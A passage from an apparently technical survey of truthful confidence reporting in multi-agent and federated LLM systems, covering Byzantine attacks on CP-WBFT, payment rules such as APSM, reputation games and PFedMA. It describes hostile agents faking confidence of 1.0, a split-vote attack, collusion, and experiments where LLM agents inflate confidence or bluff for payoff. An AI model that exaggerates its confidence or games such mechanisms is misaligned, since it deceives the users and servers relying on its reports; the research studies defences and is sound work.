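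Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. In three of the tests below, the group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile agent that always reported 1.0. In the HMMT-25 test, four agents ran GPT-5.6-sol, and three hostile agents sent answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy on a complete graph before and after they exchanged answers. SAC (Self-Anchored Consensus) is the paper's own method.

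| Test | Hostile agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 1 of 7 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH, competition problems | 1 of 7 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| AIME 2025, a harder competition | 1 of 7 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, a harder competition | 3 of 7 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

One liar reduced the strong agents' accuracy on AIME to zero. Accuracy may have fallen less on MATH because some honest agents also reported a confidence of 1.0 and so had no reason to copy the liar.

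SAC doesn't use what agents report about themselves, so a dishonest agent can't raise its score by claiming to be confident. Each agent uses its own model to solve the problem and score every neighbour's answer from 0 to 1. It discards up to three of the answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and then revises its answer using the rest. This requires extra computation, since seven agents need 91 model calls to answer one question over six rounds.

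The attack was fairly easy for SAC to resist, because a model that solves the problem itself can usually detect that an answer to a different question is wrong. A plausible wrong answer would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of attack, and that an overconfident agent could give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

### Why a probe needs access to the model

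A probe needs the model's activations, which in a federated system are on the client's machine, so the client would run the probe itself. As with any other confidence report, it could send a score other than the one it calculated. It could also run the probe on a different answer that scores well. The server would need proof that the client calculated the score from the answer it sent.

The server could instead run the client's model itself, but the client would then have to hand over the model and probably the private examples in its prompt, which federation is meant to avoid. Clients that use commercial models through an API usually can't supply activations. Zheng and colleagues used only stated confidence for the GPT models.

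Even a correctly calculated score could mislead, because the probe was trained on answers that were not written to deceive it. A hostile client could try many wordings of a wrong answer and send the one with the highest score. The probes also need a large set of labelled answers from each model, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on one subject works on another.

### What six out of seven means for the limit

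Zheng and colleagues state in a diagram that CP-WBFT can tolerate far more faulty agents than the classical limit of one-third. This does not contradict Lamport and colleagues' proof of that limit, which applies when agents must reach agreement whatever the faulty ones do, including sending conflicting messages. In the CP-WBFT tests, the faulty agents followed the procedure, and success meant a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues' simplest baseline also exceeds one-third by this measure. With fixed answers and three faulty agents out of seven, the group was right in every round because the four correct agents formed a majority.

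If each agent works out the result for itself, as in the diagram, CP-WBFT does not guarantee agreement even with one liar. Suppose the liar tells three honest agents that the answer is 18 and the other three that it is 36, both times with a confidence of 1.0. Each group adopts the answer and the confidence it hears. In the second stage, the two answers have the same average confidence and three honest supporters each. The liar then tells each group that it supports that group's answer, so each group counts four votes to three for its own answer. The honest agents end up divided, whereas the classical method would keep the loyal generals in agreement even with two traitors among seven.

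A federated system with an honest server avoids this problem because the server sends everyone the same result. The clients therefore agree no matter how many of them lie, and the one-third limit does not apply. The result can still be wrong, and under CP-WBFT's rule a single report of 1.0 would be enough to make it wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude from their pilot that groups of language-model agents are more reliable than traditional ones. Later experiments on agreement cast doubt on this. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on a common number when none preferred a particular value. The agents did not reliably agree even when all were honest, and larger groups did worse. Adding a few Byzantine agents lowered the success rate further, mostly because groups stalled or ran out of time and rarely because they settled on a corrupted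 value. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that agents failed to agree even where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists. Adding filters from that theory improved agreement by an amount that depended on how the agents were connected.

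## Audited Pivot Scoring: paying agents to report confidence truthfully

Under CP-WBFT's rule, one false confidence report of 1.0 can decide the result, and FERA assumes that no client would send one. A server could instead make false reports unprofitable. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a payment rule under which a client earns most by reporting its true confidence. Here the clients are language-model agents, and the server is the platform that coordinates them.

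The proposal separates a client's belief q, its own estimate of the chance that its answer is right, from the confidence r it reports. Even a hospital with perfectly calibrated beliefs may exaggerate, because calibration improves q but does not change what the hospital gains by reporting a higher r.

### When the score is the only payoff

A scoring rule pays a client according to its report and whether its answer turns out to be right. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

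$$S(r, y) = 1 - (r - y)^2$$

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A client with belief q expects a score of

$$q\,[1 - (1-r)^2] + (1-q)\,[1 - r^2] = 1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2$$

The client controls only r, and the last term lowers its expected score unless r equals q. Reporting its true belief is therefore the only way for the client to maximize its expected score, which makes the rule strictly proper. For example, a client with a belief of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.790 if it reports 0.7 and 0.706 if it reports 0.99.

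Without the squaring, the same client would do best to claim certainty. If the server paid 1 − |r − y|, the client would expect 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1.

The proof also assumes that the client cares only about its expected score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show how a prize for the best score violates this assumption. Suppose two forecasters believe that an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she believes has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she believes has an 80% chance.

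The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results modelled what the other entrants were likely to submit and searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. A server that kept only the clients with the highest Brier scores would encourage clients to do the same. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner can be strictly truthful, so they use a lottery in which better scores improve the odds.

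### When exaggeration pays

Selection by confidence gives clients a second payoff. Suppose the server uses only the most confident answers, and a place among them is worth b to a client that would narrowly miss one by reporting its belief. Let η be the weight on the Brier payment. Inflating the report by d costs the client ηd² in expected score, so a lie that wins the place pays whenever

$$b > \eta d^2$$

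With b = 0.05 and η = 1, a client can gain by inflating its reported confidence by up to 0.22. Making η a hundred times larger only reduces this limit to 0.022. No finite η removes the incentive entirely, because the client gains all of b when it crosses the cut-off, while the penalty for a small enough lie is close to zero.

Weights that rise smoothly with confidence have no cut-off, but they don't solve the problem. If influence is worth b per unit of reported confidence, the client maximizes br − η(r − q)². The derivative, b − 2η(r − q), is zero at

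$$r = q + \frac{b}{2\eta}$$

With b = 0.2 and η = 1, the client adds 0.10 to every report, up to the maximum of 1. Under a cut-off, only clients close enough to reach it gain from inflating their reports, but under smooth weights, every client with a belief below 1 gains from some inflation. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) explain in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that the gain from influence rises in proportion to the report, while the score is flat at the true belief, so a small inflation barely lowers the score.

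If every client had the same b, the server could subtract b/(2η) from each report, except where reports had hit the maximum. But clients will usually value influence differently, and the server may not know by how much.

### What agents did when confidence won them a place

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models act on these incentives, using 200 queries from AgentWebBench, a set of web-search tasks. Six agents competed on each query, two each running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent found material and stated how likely it was to be relevant, and the server had room for material from two agents. The researchers then kept the material and initial confidence fixed and asked each agent for a final report under three descriptions of what it would earn.

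| What the agent would earn | Average change in confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on the report | 0 | 0% |
| A reward for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| A reward for selection and a Brier payment | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Changes are relative to the first row, and eligible agents are those whose initial confidence was too low for selection. The Brier payment reduced exaggeration by about two-thirds, but half the eligible agents still exaggerated enough to cross the selection threshold.

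A client that only maximized its payoff would have crossed the cut-off more often. In these experiments selection was worth 1 and η was 1, so any lie that won a place gained the client 1 and lowered its expected score by less than 1. The agents may have been reluctant to lie, or they may have miscalculated the payoffs. When they were given a tool that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off despite the Brier payment, which suggests that miscalculation was part of the reason.

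Some models hardly respond to a payment rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that a right answer would score 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but their average abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate from 20% to 91% when t was 0.75.

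A hospital that runs such a model could not rely on it to follow a payment rule stated in its prompt. This does not protect the server, because the hospital's staff can write a few lines of code to choose the most profitable report.

### Better beliefs, same incentive

Zhou and colleagues also tested agents that start with better beliefs, using collaborative calibration, in which agents deliberate before settling on their confidence. The average squared error of the beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198. A program then chose each agent's most profitable report, given a reward for selection and a Brier payment. These reports differed from the improved beliefs by 0.221 on average. Only 2.5% of queries had the same agents selected in the same order as under honest reporting.

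DeepSeek had the best-calibrated initial beliefs, but its most profitable reports differed most from those beliefs. Its beliefs had an average squared error of 0.138, compared with more than 0.5 for both Qwen models, while its reports differed from its beliefs by 0.668 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. An agent that correctly gives its material a low chance of being relevant has to raise its report further to reach the cut-off. The program chose the reports, so the larger difference doesn't mean that DeepSeek is more dishonest.

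The lies also made the results worse. In another test, six specialist agents diagnosed faults in 50 databases, and the server could forward two of their diagnoses. By the benchmark's standard, the server succeeded on 90.7% of the faults when the agents reported truthfully, but on 62.7% when they gave the reports that earned them the most under a Brier payment.

### The payment, term by term

The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM) requires clients to fix their answers before they report confidence. The server ranks the reports and gives the top answers a limited number of places, each with a published value. It then pays client i

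$$T_i = -G_i - P_i + \frac{z_i}{\varepsilon}\big[x_i y_i + \eta\, S(r_i, y_i)\big]$$

G_i is the value to the client of being selected, for example in publicity or future business. The server takes this amount back, so the client doesn't profit from selection alone.

P_i is the pivot charge, a device from auction theory that makes each participant pay for the harm it does to the others. For every client except i, the server multiplies the value of the client's place by its reported confidence, then adds up the results. It repeats the sum with the places reassigned as if client i had not taken part. The charge is the amount by which client i's presence lowers the total, so it is zero if client i displaces nobody.

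In return, the client earns x_i, the value of its place, if its answer proves right. Suppose it takes the last place from a client that reported confidence r_j. It expects to earn x_i q, where q is the probability that its answer is right, and pays x_i r_j, so it gains from the swap only if q exceeds r_j. If r_j is honest, the server would want the swap under the same condition.

The factor z_i/ε adjusts the payment for random audits. The server cannot check every answer against the truth, so after the clients report, it checks each answer with probability ε. The variable z_i is 1 if the server audits client i and 0 otherwise. Dividing by ε keeps the expected payment the same as if the server checked every answer. With ε = 0.1, a client receives ten times the amount with probability 0.1.

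The chance of an audit must not depend on the client's report, and the server must audit rejected answers too. If it audited only selected answers, a client could earn a score only by being selected, which would again reward exaggerated confidence.

The Brier score gives each client a reason to report its exact belief. Without it, a client could send any report that led to the same best selection and lose nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a client with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without loss. With all the terms in place, reporting truthfully is a client's single best choice whatever the other clients send, and a client that misreports by d loses at least ηd².

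### Three hospitals and two places

Suppose three hospitals answer a question and the server has two places, worth 1 and 0.63 as in the experiments. Hospital A believes its answer is right with probability 0.80, B with 0.60 and C with 0.50. Selection is worth 1 to each of them, and η is 1. A and B report honestly. C can do the same, or report 0.61 and take B's place. The table shows what C expects to gain.

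| | C reports 0.50 | C reports 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 1 |
| Benefit taken back | 0 | −1 |
| Credit if the answer is right | 0 | 0.315 |
| Pivot charge | 0 | −0.378 |
| Brier payment | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| Total | 0.750 | 0.675 |

The credit is 0.63 × 0.50. The pivot charge is 0.63 × 0.60, since B would have held the second place if C had stayed out. C therefore loses 0.075 by lying. If the server paid only the Brier score, C would expect 1.738 from lying and 0.750 from honesty.

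If all three agents are honest, A receives 0.103 in cash on average, B pays 0.177, and C receives 0.750 even though the server doesn't use its answer. C receives the most cash because A and B each gain 1 from being selected, and the server charges them for that benefit. With the benefit included, A is best off at 1.103, followed by B at 0.823 and C at 0.750.

### Compensated scoring

A simpler rule takes back the benefit of selection and pays the audited Brier score, with no pivot charge and no credit for right answers. The idea comes from Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). In his example, a mayor asks a forecaster for the chance of rain and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the ceremony held there.

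Boutilier has the mayor pay a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from her decision. This leaves the forecaster with only the score, so he again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that any payment that makes honesty best must have this form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal in advance how high the chance must be, as long as she promises to deduct the forecaster's gain from any decision she makes. But a forecaster who expects to lose money overall may refuse to take part, so she may have to pay him more.

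With the three hospitals, compensated scoring also makes honesty C's best choice, but C loses only 0.012 by lying, about a sixth of its loss under APSM. The smaller loss matters if clients sometimes misjudge their payoffs. Zhou and colleagues compared the rules by giving their language-model agents the tool that lists expected payoffs and letting them choose their own reports.

| | Brier payment alone | Compensated scoring | APSM |
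|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Average squared error of the reports | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Both rules removed nearly all the exaggeration. Compensated scoring matched the honest selection on more queries than APSM did and kept reports closer to agents' beliefs. Agents also found the best-paying report more often under compensated scoring (93.7% of the time, versus 86.7% under APSM), perhaps because its payoffs are simpler. Under APSM, reports were slightly more accurate and fewer agents crossed the cut-off.

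APSM did better than compensated scoring when a program chose the reports and the experimenters added random errors to its payoff calculations. With the larger errors they tried, the selection changed in 11.2% of cases under APSM and 18.6% under compensated scoring. Compensated scoring would need about eight times the Brier payment to match APSM, and Zhou and colleagues note that this would multiply the payment's audit-related variance by 64. With exact calculations, both rules reproduced the honest selection every time, so the evidence favours compensated scoring, the simpler rule, for agents that can look up their payoffs. The case for APSM depends on errors, either in the client's calculations or in the server's estimate of what selection is worth.

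### Rare audits and wrong estimates

Auditing fewer answers saves work but makes payments more variable. When the server audited 10% of answers, the variance of payments was 15.4 times as high as under full audits in the web-search test and 30.1 times as high in the database test. The server audited none of the six agents in just over half of the rounds, as expected from 0.9⁶ = 0.53.

With a 10% audit rate, Hospital B would pay 1.315 on every question, which covers the benefit of selection and the pivot charge. It would get nothing back on nine questions out of ten, and on the tenth it would receive 14.7 if its answer was right and 6.4 if it was wrong. It would still pay 0.177 per question on average, but the theory assumes clients care only about averages, and a hospital with a fixed budget may not.

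The server also has to know what selection is worth to each client. Suppose it takes back 1 from Hospital C when the true benefit is 1.05, so C keeps 0.05 if selected. Under compensated scoring, lying loses C only 0.012, so C gains overall. Under APSM, lying loses C 0.075, so C is worse off. In general, a leftover benefit of 0.05 makes it profitable to inflate a report by up to 0.22 under compensated scoring, but only by about 0.07 under APSM when the second place is at stake.

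Even APSM was sensitive to errors in the estimated benefit. In the web-search test, with a program choosing the reports, a 5% error cut the share of queries with the honest selection from 100% to 46.5%. Under compensated scoring, the share fell to about 15%. Boutilier proves that if the server knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, a client can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. This limits the incentive to misreport but does not remove it.

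### Collusion, outside motives and the choice of answer

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover clients that work together. In the three-hospital example, B and C could gain by colluding. If C lowers its report from 0.50 to 0.30, it loses 0.04 in expected score, but B's pivot charge falls by 0.63 × 0.20 = 0.126. B could pay C for its loss and keep the rest. The selection would not change, so the server would have little sign of collusion. Compensated scoring does not have this weakness because no client's payment depends on another's report once the server has taken back the benefit of selection.

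The guarantee also does not cover benefits outside the server's control. Suppose a hostile client in C's position knows that its answer is wrong and reports 0.61 to take the second place. It loses 0.372 in expected score and pays a pivot charge of 0.378. The attack therefore costs 0.75 in total, and is worthwhile for any attacker who values the harm at more than that. The server could raise η, but it would need to know how much the attacker would gain.

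Wüthrich and colleagues prove that when reporters have private interests in a decision that depends on their reports, no payment rule with a finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the size of those interests divided by the budget. However, a large enough budget can deter a rational outsider from bribing clients to lie by making the bribes too expensive to be worthwhile.

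Neither rule stops a client from choosing its answer strategically. The theory takes the answers as fixed, but a client's expected Brier score rises with its certainty, even certainty that its answer is wrong. Hospital B expects a total of 0.823 from its honest answer, but it would get a perfect score of 1 by sending an answer it knew to be nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0. The server would lose a useful answer even though every confidence report was truthful.

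### What a federation would need

A federation that pays hospitals according to the weight their answers receive creates much of the incentive to misreport confidence. It could instead pay them by an audited Brier score, which would amount to compensated scoring with a deduction of zero. If selection also brings other benefits, such as prestige or referrals, the federation would have to estimate their monetary value and deduct it from the payment.

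Clients would have to report a probability of being right. FERA's clients report token entropy, which a server cannot score against the truth. The federation would also need someone to determine which answers are right. With 1,000 questions, five hospitals and a 10% audit rate, clinicians would check about 500 answers, including many the server never used. This is practical for drug doses that experts can look up, but harder when the right treatment is uncertain. Peer prediction, which scores reports against one another, is meant for cases where nobody can supply the truth.

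Another problem with APSM's pivot charge is that it assumes the value of the selected answers is the sum of their individual values, which compensated scoring does not. This assumption suits a search engine that shows documents from several sources. But if three hospitals recommend the same dose, the third recommendation adds much less than the first, so the charge would not match the harm done by displacing it.

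The server must also fund the payments to the three honest hospitals, which total 0.676 per question on average. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that payment schemes that reward honesty generally cannot balance exactly, so the organizer has to put in money.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a scheme in which clients wager their own money. Each client sends a prediction and a wager w, which also serves as its weight. The client earns w(s − m − cw), where s is its score, m is a benchmark based on the other clients and c is a constant. A client that expects to beat the benchmark by A does best to wager A/(2c), and one that expects to fall short wagers nothing. In tests with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the scheme worked about as well as methods that train the weights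 centrally.

If clients care only about the payout, each does best in this scheme by predicting honestly, whatever the others do. If clients also value influence at v per unit of wager, the best wager rises to (A + v)/(2c), so they exaggerate as they do with smooth weights. The organizer can also lose money on a question, but Luo and colleagues prove that the loss has a fixed limit.

Some hospitals may be unable to pay one another. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies repeated allocation without money, where the organizer can audit claims afterwards and impose only limited punishments. Hospitals that expect to work together for years might also want to protect their reputations, an incentive that *The Confidence Game* (2026) models.

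## The Confidence Game: whether reputation keeps reports honest

A server that cannot pay for truthful reports might still get them if clients want to protect their reputations. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (October 2026) study this incentive in a model with one user and one AI agent. The user cannot fine the agent or pay it for accuracy, and can only stop giving it work.

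### One round with numbers

The user cannot see whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether its ability is high or low. In each of two rounds, the agent receives a task, learns its true chance of success, and reports that chance as high or low. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one sends whichever report will earn it more in fees. The user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself, which takes effort but always works. If she does it herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done.

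In the experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. If she does it herself, her effort takes away 0.50, leaving her with 0.50. If she delegates it, she pays the agent a fee of 0.10 even if it fails, so she gets p − 0.10 on average, where p is the chance of success. She should therefore delegate when p is above 0.60. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so delegating is worth 0.75 to her for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one. A high-ability agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a low-ability agent 20%.

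Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to have high or low ability. Half the tasks are then easy. If all agents reported truthfully, she would delegate only the easy tasks and gain 0.25 on each, an average of 0.125 across all tasks.

If strategic agents always report high, she gets high reports on all the easy tasks and half the hard ones. Two-thirds of the high reports then come from easy tasks, so the chance of success after a high report is 0.617. That is just high enough for her to keep delegating, but she loses an average of 0.45 on each hard task she delegates, which reduces her average gain to 0.0125 per task.

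### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the user expects even strategic agents to report truthfully. She then takes every high report to mean that the task is easy. Agents fail 15% of easy tasks, so she attributes a failure to bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore bluff by reporting high, and failing won't make her think it less honest.

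The bluff also makes the agent look more capable. In the example, a high report raises the user's belief that the agent has high ability from 50% to 80%, and a low report reduces it to 20%. In the last round, a strategic agent always reports high because it has no future work to protect. The user knows this, but would still accept a high report from an agent that reported high in the first round, and would reject one from an agent that reported low. An agent that bluffs can therefore earn the fee in both rounds, while an agent that truthfully reported a hard task earns nothing in either.

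Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. For the first round, they exclude equilibria whose second-round play is worse for both sides than another available equilibrium.

### When bluffing pays

If strategic agents always report high and the user expects this, a failure after a high report lowers her belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%, and she stops delegating. A low report proves that the agent is honest, because only honest agents send one.

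A strategic agent with a hard task must therefore choose between a fee now and a fee later. Let δ be the weight it puts on the first round and 1 − δ the weight on the second. A bluff earns the first fee for certain and the second with probability 0.15, while a truthful report earns only the second. Bluffing pays if

$$\delta + 0.15(1-\delta) > 1-\delta$$

which is true when δ is above about 0.46. Below that, the strategic agent still bluffs on some hard tasks. If it never did, the user would again put failures down to bad luck, and bluffing would again be safe. With the beliefs in the example, the equilibrium bluffing rate is about 65%. Making the agent more patient does not reduce this rate. It changes only how often the user delegates in the second round.

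A good reputation can make bluffing safer. If the user is 90% sure that the agent is honest, a failure lowers her confidence to 57%, which is still high enough for her to delegate next time. The strategic agent then bluffs on every hard task, no matter how much it values future work.

### When under-reporting appears

An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence so that the user does the task herself and no failure goes on the agent's record. This report is also honest when the task is hard. Reporting low confidence on an easy task is dishonest, and it benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one.

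Honest agents report high on every easy task, which makes it difficult for the user to take a high report as a sign that a task is hard. For the user to do so, strategic agents must report high more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the two rates must differ by at least h/(1 − h), where h is the probability that the agent is honest. The difference must be at least 0.25 if h is 0.2 and at least 1.5 if h is 0.6, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Under-reporting therefore appears only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority, whatever the fee or reward. In these equilibria, strategic agents report low on every easy task and high on some of the hard ones.

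### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, as the agent. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, the payoffs and the user's beliefs. It also described the model as a strategic agent and asked it to maximise its payoff, so the experiment does not show whether the model would bluff without such instructions. For each pairing of 25 combinations of beliefs with four values of δ, the researchers asked for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one.

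The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, despite having information that it would probably fail them. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, so it almost never under-reported. The table compares its bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate for the 16 combinations of beliefs in which the user would accept a high report even if every strategic agent bluffed.

| After a failed bluff, the user | | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
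|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps delegating | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| stops delegating | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

When the agent would lose its next fee after a failure, the model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold, as the theory predicts. But it also bluffed more past the threshold when its reputation was safe, although in theory it should then have bluffed every time. At low δ, the averages in the bottom rows are close partly by coincidence. The equilibrium bluffing rate ranges from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%.

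The model's forecasts explain much of the difference. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a high report in cases where she always would. When its reputation was safe, it expected to get less than half of the next fee, although it was guaranteed the full amount. Its reports were usually consistent with these forecasts, so a model that predicted the user better would probably bluff more.

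The 56% figure also depends on the prompt. Arghal and colleagues ran the same cases with four other prompts, and bluffing rates ranged from 62% to 86%. The main prompt, which asked the model to work out its payoffs before choosing, produced the least bluffing.

### Questions the model had to answer

In a second experiment, the model estimated its own accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once as an agent in the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers.

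| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points. Only 3.5 points of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from worse answers, and Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the game had this effect. The reports also became less informative, which is clearer evidence of strategic reporting. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, and confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right.

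### What bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues then used the bluffing rates from the first experiment to calculate how much a user would lose by taking reports at face value. On average, she would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from lost information, and she could not recover it even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs. Being sceptical can keep her from delegating too much, but she still would not know which high reports are true.

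These figures cover both rounds, but the experiment measured only the first. For the second round, the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff, as the theory predicts. If all agents were strategic, a user who believed their reports would be worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents had high ability.

### A server that may never learn the outcome

In a federation, the server takes the user's place, and using a client's answer corresponds to delegating a task. The user in the game learns whether each delegated task succeeded, but a server may never get feedback on whether the dose it recommended was right. Without that feedback, reputation loses most of its power to keep clients' reports honest.

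*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models an expert who wants to appear competent and may face a question nobody can answer. If nobody ever checks, an expert who doesn't know the answer can claim to know it at no risk, so full honesty is impossible.

Checking the answer is not enough to fix this in their model. A wrong guess reveals only that the expert did not know, as saying "I don't know" would have, and the guess might have been right. Checking whether the question was answerable helps more. A competent expert can then admit ignorance, confident that the check will show the question was unanswerable, while an incompetent expert who guesses risks being caught answering an unanswerable question.

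A server should not expect fully honest reports, even if it always learns the right answer. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an expert who wants to seem well informed typically does not report truthfully and conveys only part of what they know. According to the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008), the most informative equilibrium in this model uses at most two messages. A server that asks clients for their confidence to two decimal places might therefore learn only whether it is high or low.

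Unlike the user in the game, a server can audit answers it did not use, as under APSM, so a client cannot hide a likely failure by reporting low confidence.

The server can also check many answers. Suppose half of a client's questions are hard and it bluffs on all of them. With the success rates used in the game, its high-confidence answers will be right 50% of the time, compared with 85% for an honest client. If the server checks 20 of them, it should find about ten right. An honest client would do that badly in only about one in 4,000 such checks. This is a reason to keep a reliability record, as the PFedMA system does, though a client can protect its record by bluffing rarely.

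### Several clients at once

Hearing from several clients can help the server judge how hard a question is, which is why Backus and Little suggest consulting several experts. If four hospitals with good records report low confidence and a fifth reports 0.95, the question may be unanswerable and the fifth hospital may be bluffing. But the fifth could also be the only hospital with a neonatal unit, and so the only one with relevant data. The comparison works best when clients know similar things, but that is also when a federation gains least from combining their knowledge.

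Competition between clients does not by itself make them honest. *Learning from Experts* reports another result from Ottaviani and Sørensen, that experts who care about their reputation relative to rivals behave just as they would alone. Rivals can also increase the pressure to exaggerate, because a client in a federation may lose its place to a more confident one, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The game does not include this pressure, since its user has only one agent.

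*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for a judge who hears an expert and a quack and must pick the expert. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth. The quack doesn't know the truth but sends reports with the same overall distribution as the true values. For example, if true values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so are the quack's reports. A server could therefore get honest reports from a well-informed client but still be unable to detect an ignorant one by looking for unusual reporting patterns.

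### Returning under a new name

Reputation also fails if a client with a bad record can register again as a newcomer. In the example, the user was willing to delegate to an agent she knew nothing about, so an agent that fails after a bluff can come back under a new name and earn the next fee of 0.10. If a new account costs less than that, the threat of losing future work no longer deters bluffing. *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring* (2013) states the general condition that a new identity must cost more than a clean record is worth.

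Returning bluffers also hurt honest newcomers, because the more bluffers return, the less likely a newcomer is to be honest. If high and low ability are equally likely, the user does best to ignore high reports from all newcomers once fewer than 44% of them are honest.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when identities are free. In their model, randomly paired players either cooperate or cheat. The players can sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them at first, which discourages players from starting again under a new identity. If newcomers replace 10% of players each round, the players lose about 5% of the value of full cooperation to these dues. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium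 does much better.

A server could similarly give new clients little weight until they have a record. This would protect it from bluffers who rejoin as new clients, but it would also underuse the reports of a neonatal unit that had just joined. An entry fee would let the server trust newcomers sooner, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee can exclude poorer participants and still be too small to deter rich ones.

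In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each participant can obtain only once. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies a single pseudonym, using a cryptographic signature that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it certified. A federation of hospitals could more simply allow one account per licensed hospital. Enforcing such a limit would be much harder in a federation open to anyone with a computer, which would first need a reliable way to tell whether two applicants were the same person.

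## PFedMA: judging the content and the record of each client

A server can also disregard a client's confidence and judge what the client wrote. *PFedMA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that checks each reply for manipulation, weak evidence and disagreement with the other clients. The server drops suspicious replies entirely, whereas FERA's critique tries to repair faulty reasoning. PFedMA's server also keeps a record of each client's scores, which helps it choose which clients to ask next.

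In each round, the server identifies the question's field, and a language model called the orchestrator selects clients with expertise in that field. Each client removes private details and returns a final answer, the claims that support it and the evidence for each claim. The client also reports its confidence and estimates how well the question fits its field. Li and colleagues do not treat either number as a measure of reliability, because a client could manipulate it. A reported confidence of 1.0, which could decide the result under CP-WBFT, therefore does not help a reply pass PFedMA's checks.

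The orchestrator merges the replies that pass, rewrites the question to focus on whatever remains unresolved, and starts another round if it needs one.

### Three scores and a threshold

Each score is meant to run from 0 to 1, and higher is more suspicious.

For the intent score, a separate language model, the judge, rates every sentence of the reply for four kinds of manipulation: overriding instructions, claiming false authority, trying to influence how the server combines replies, and replacing the task with a different one. The server then combines the sentence ratings x₁ to x_J:

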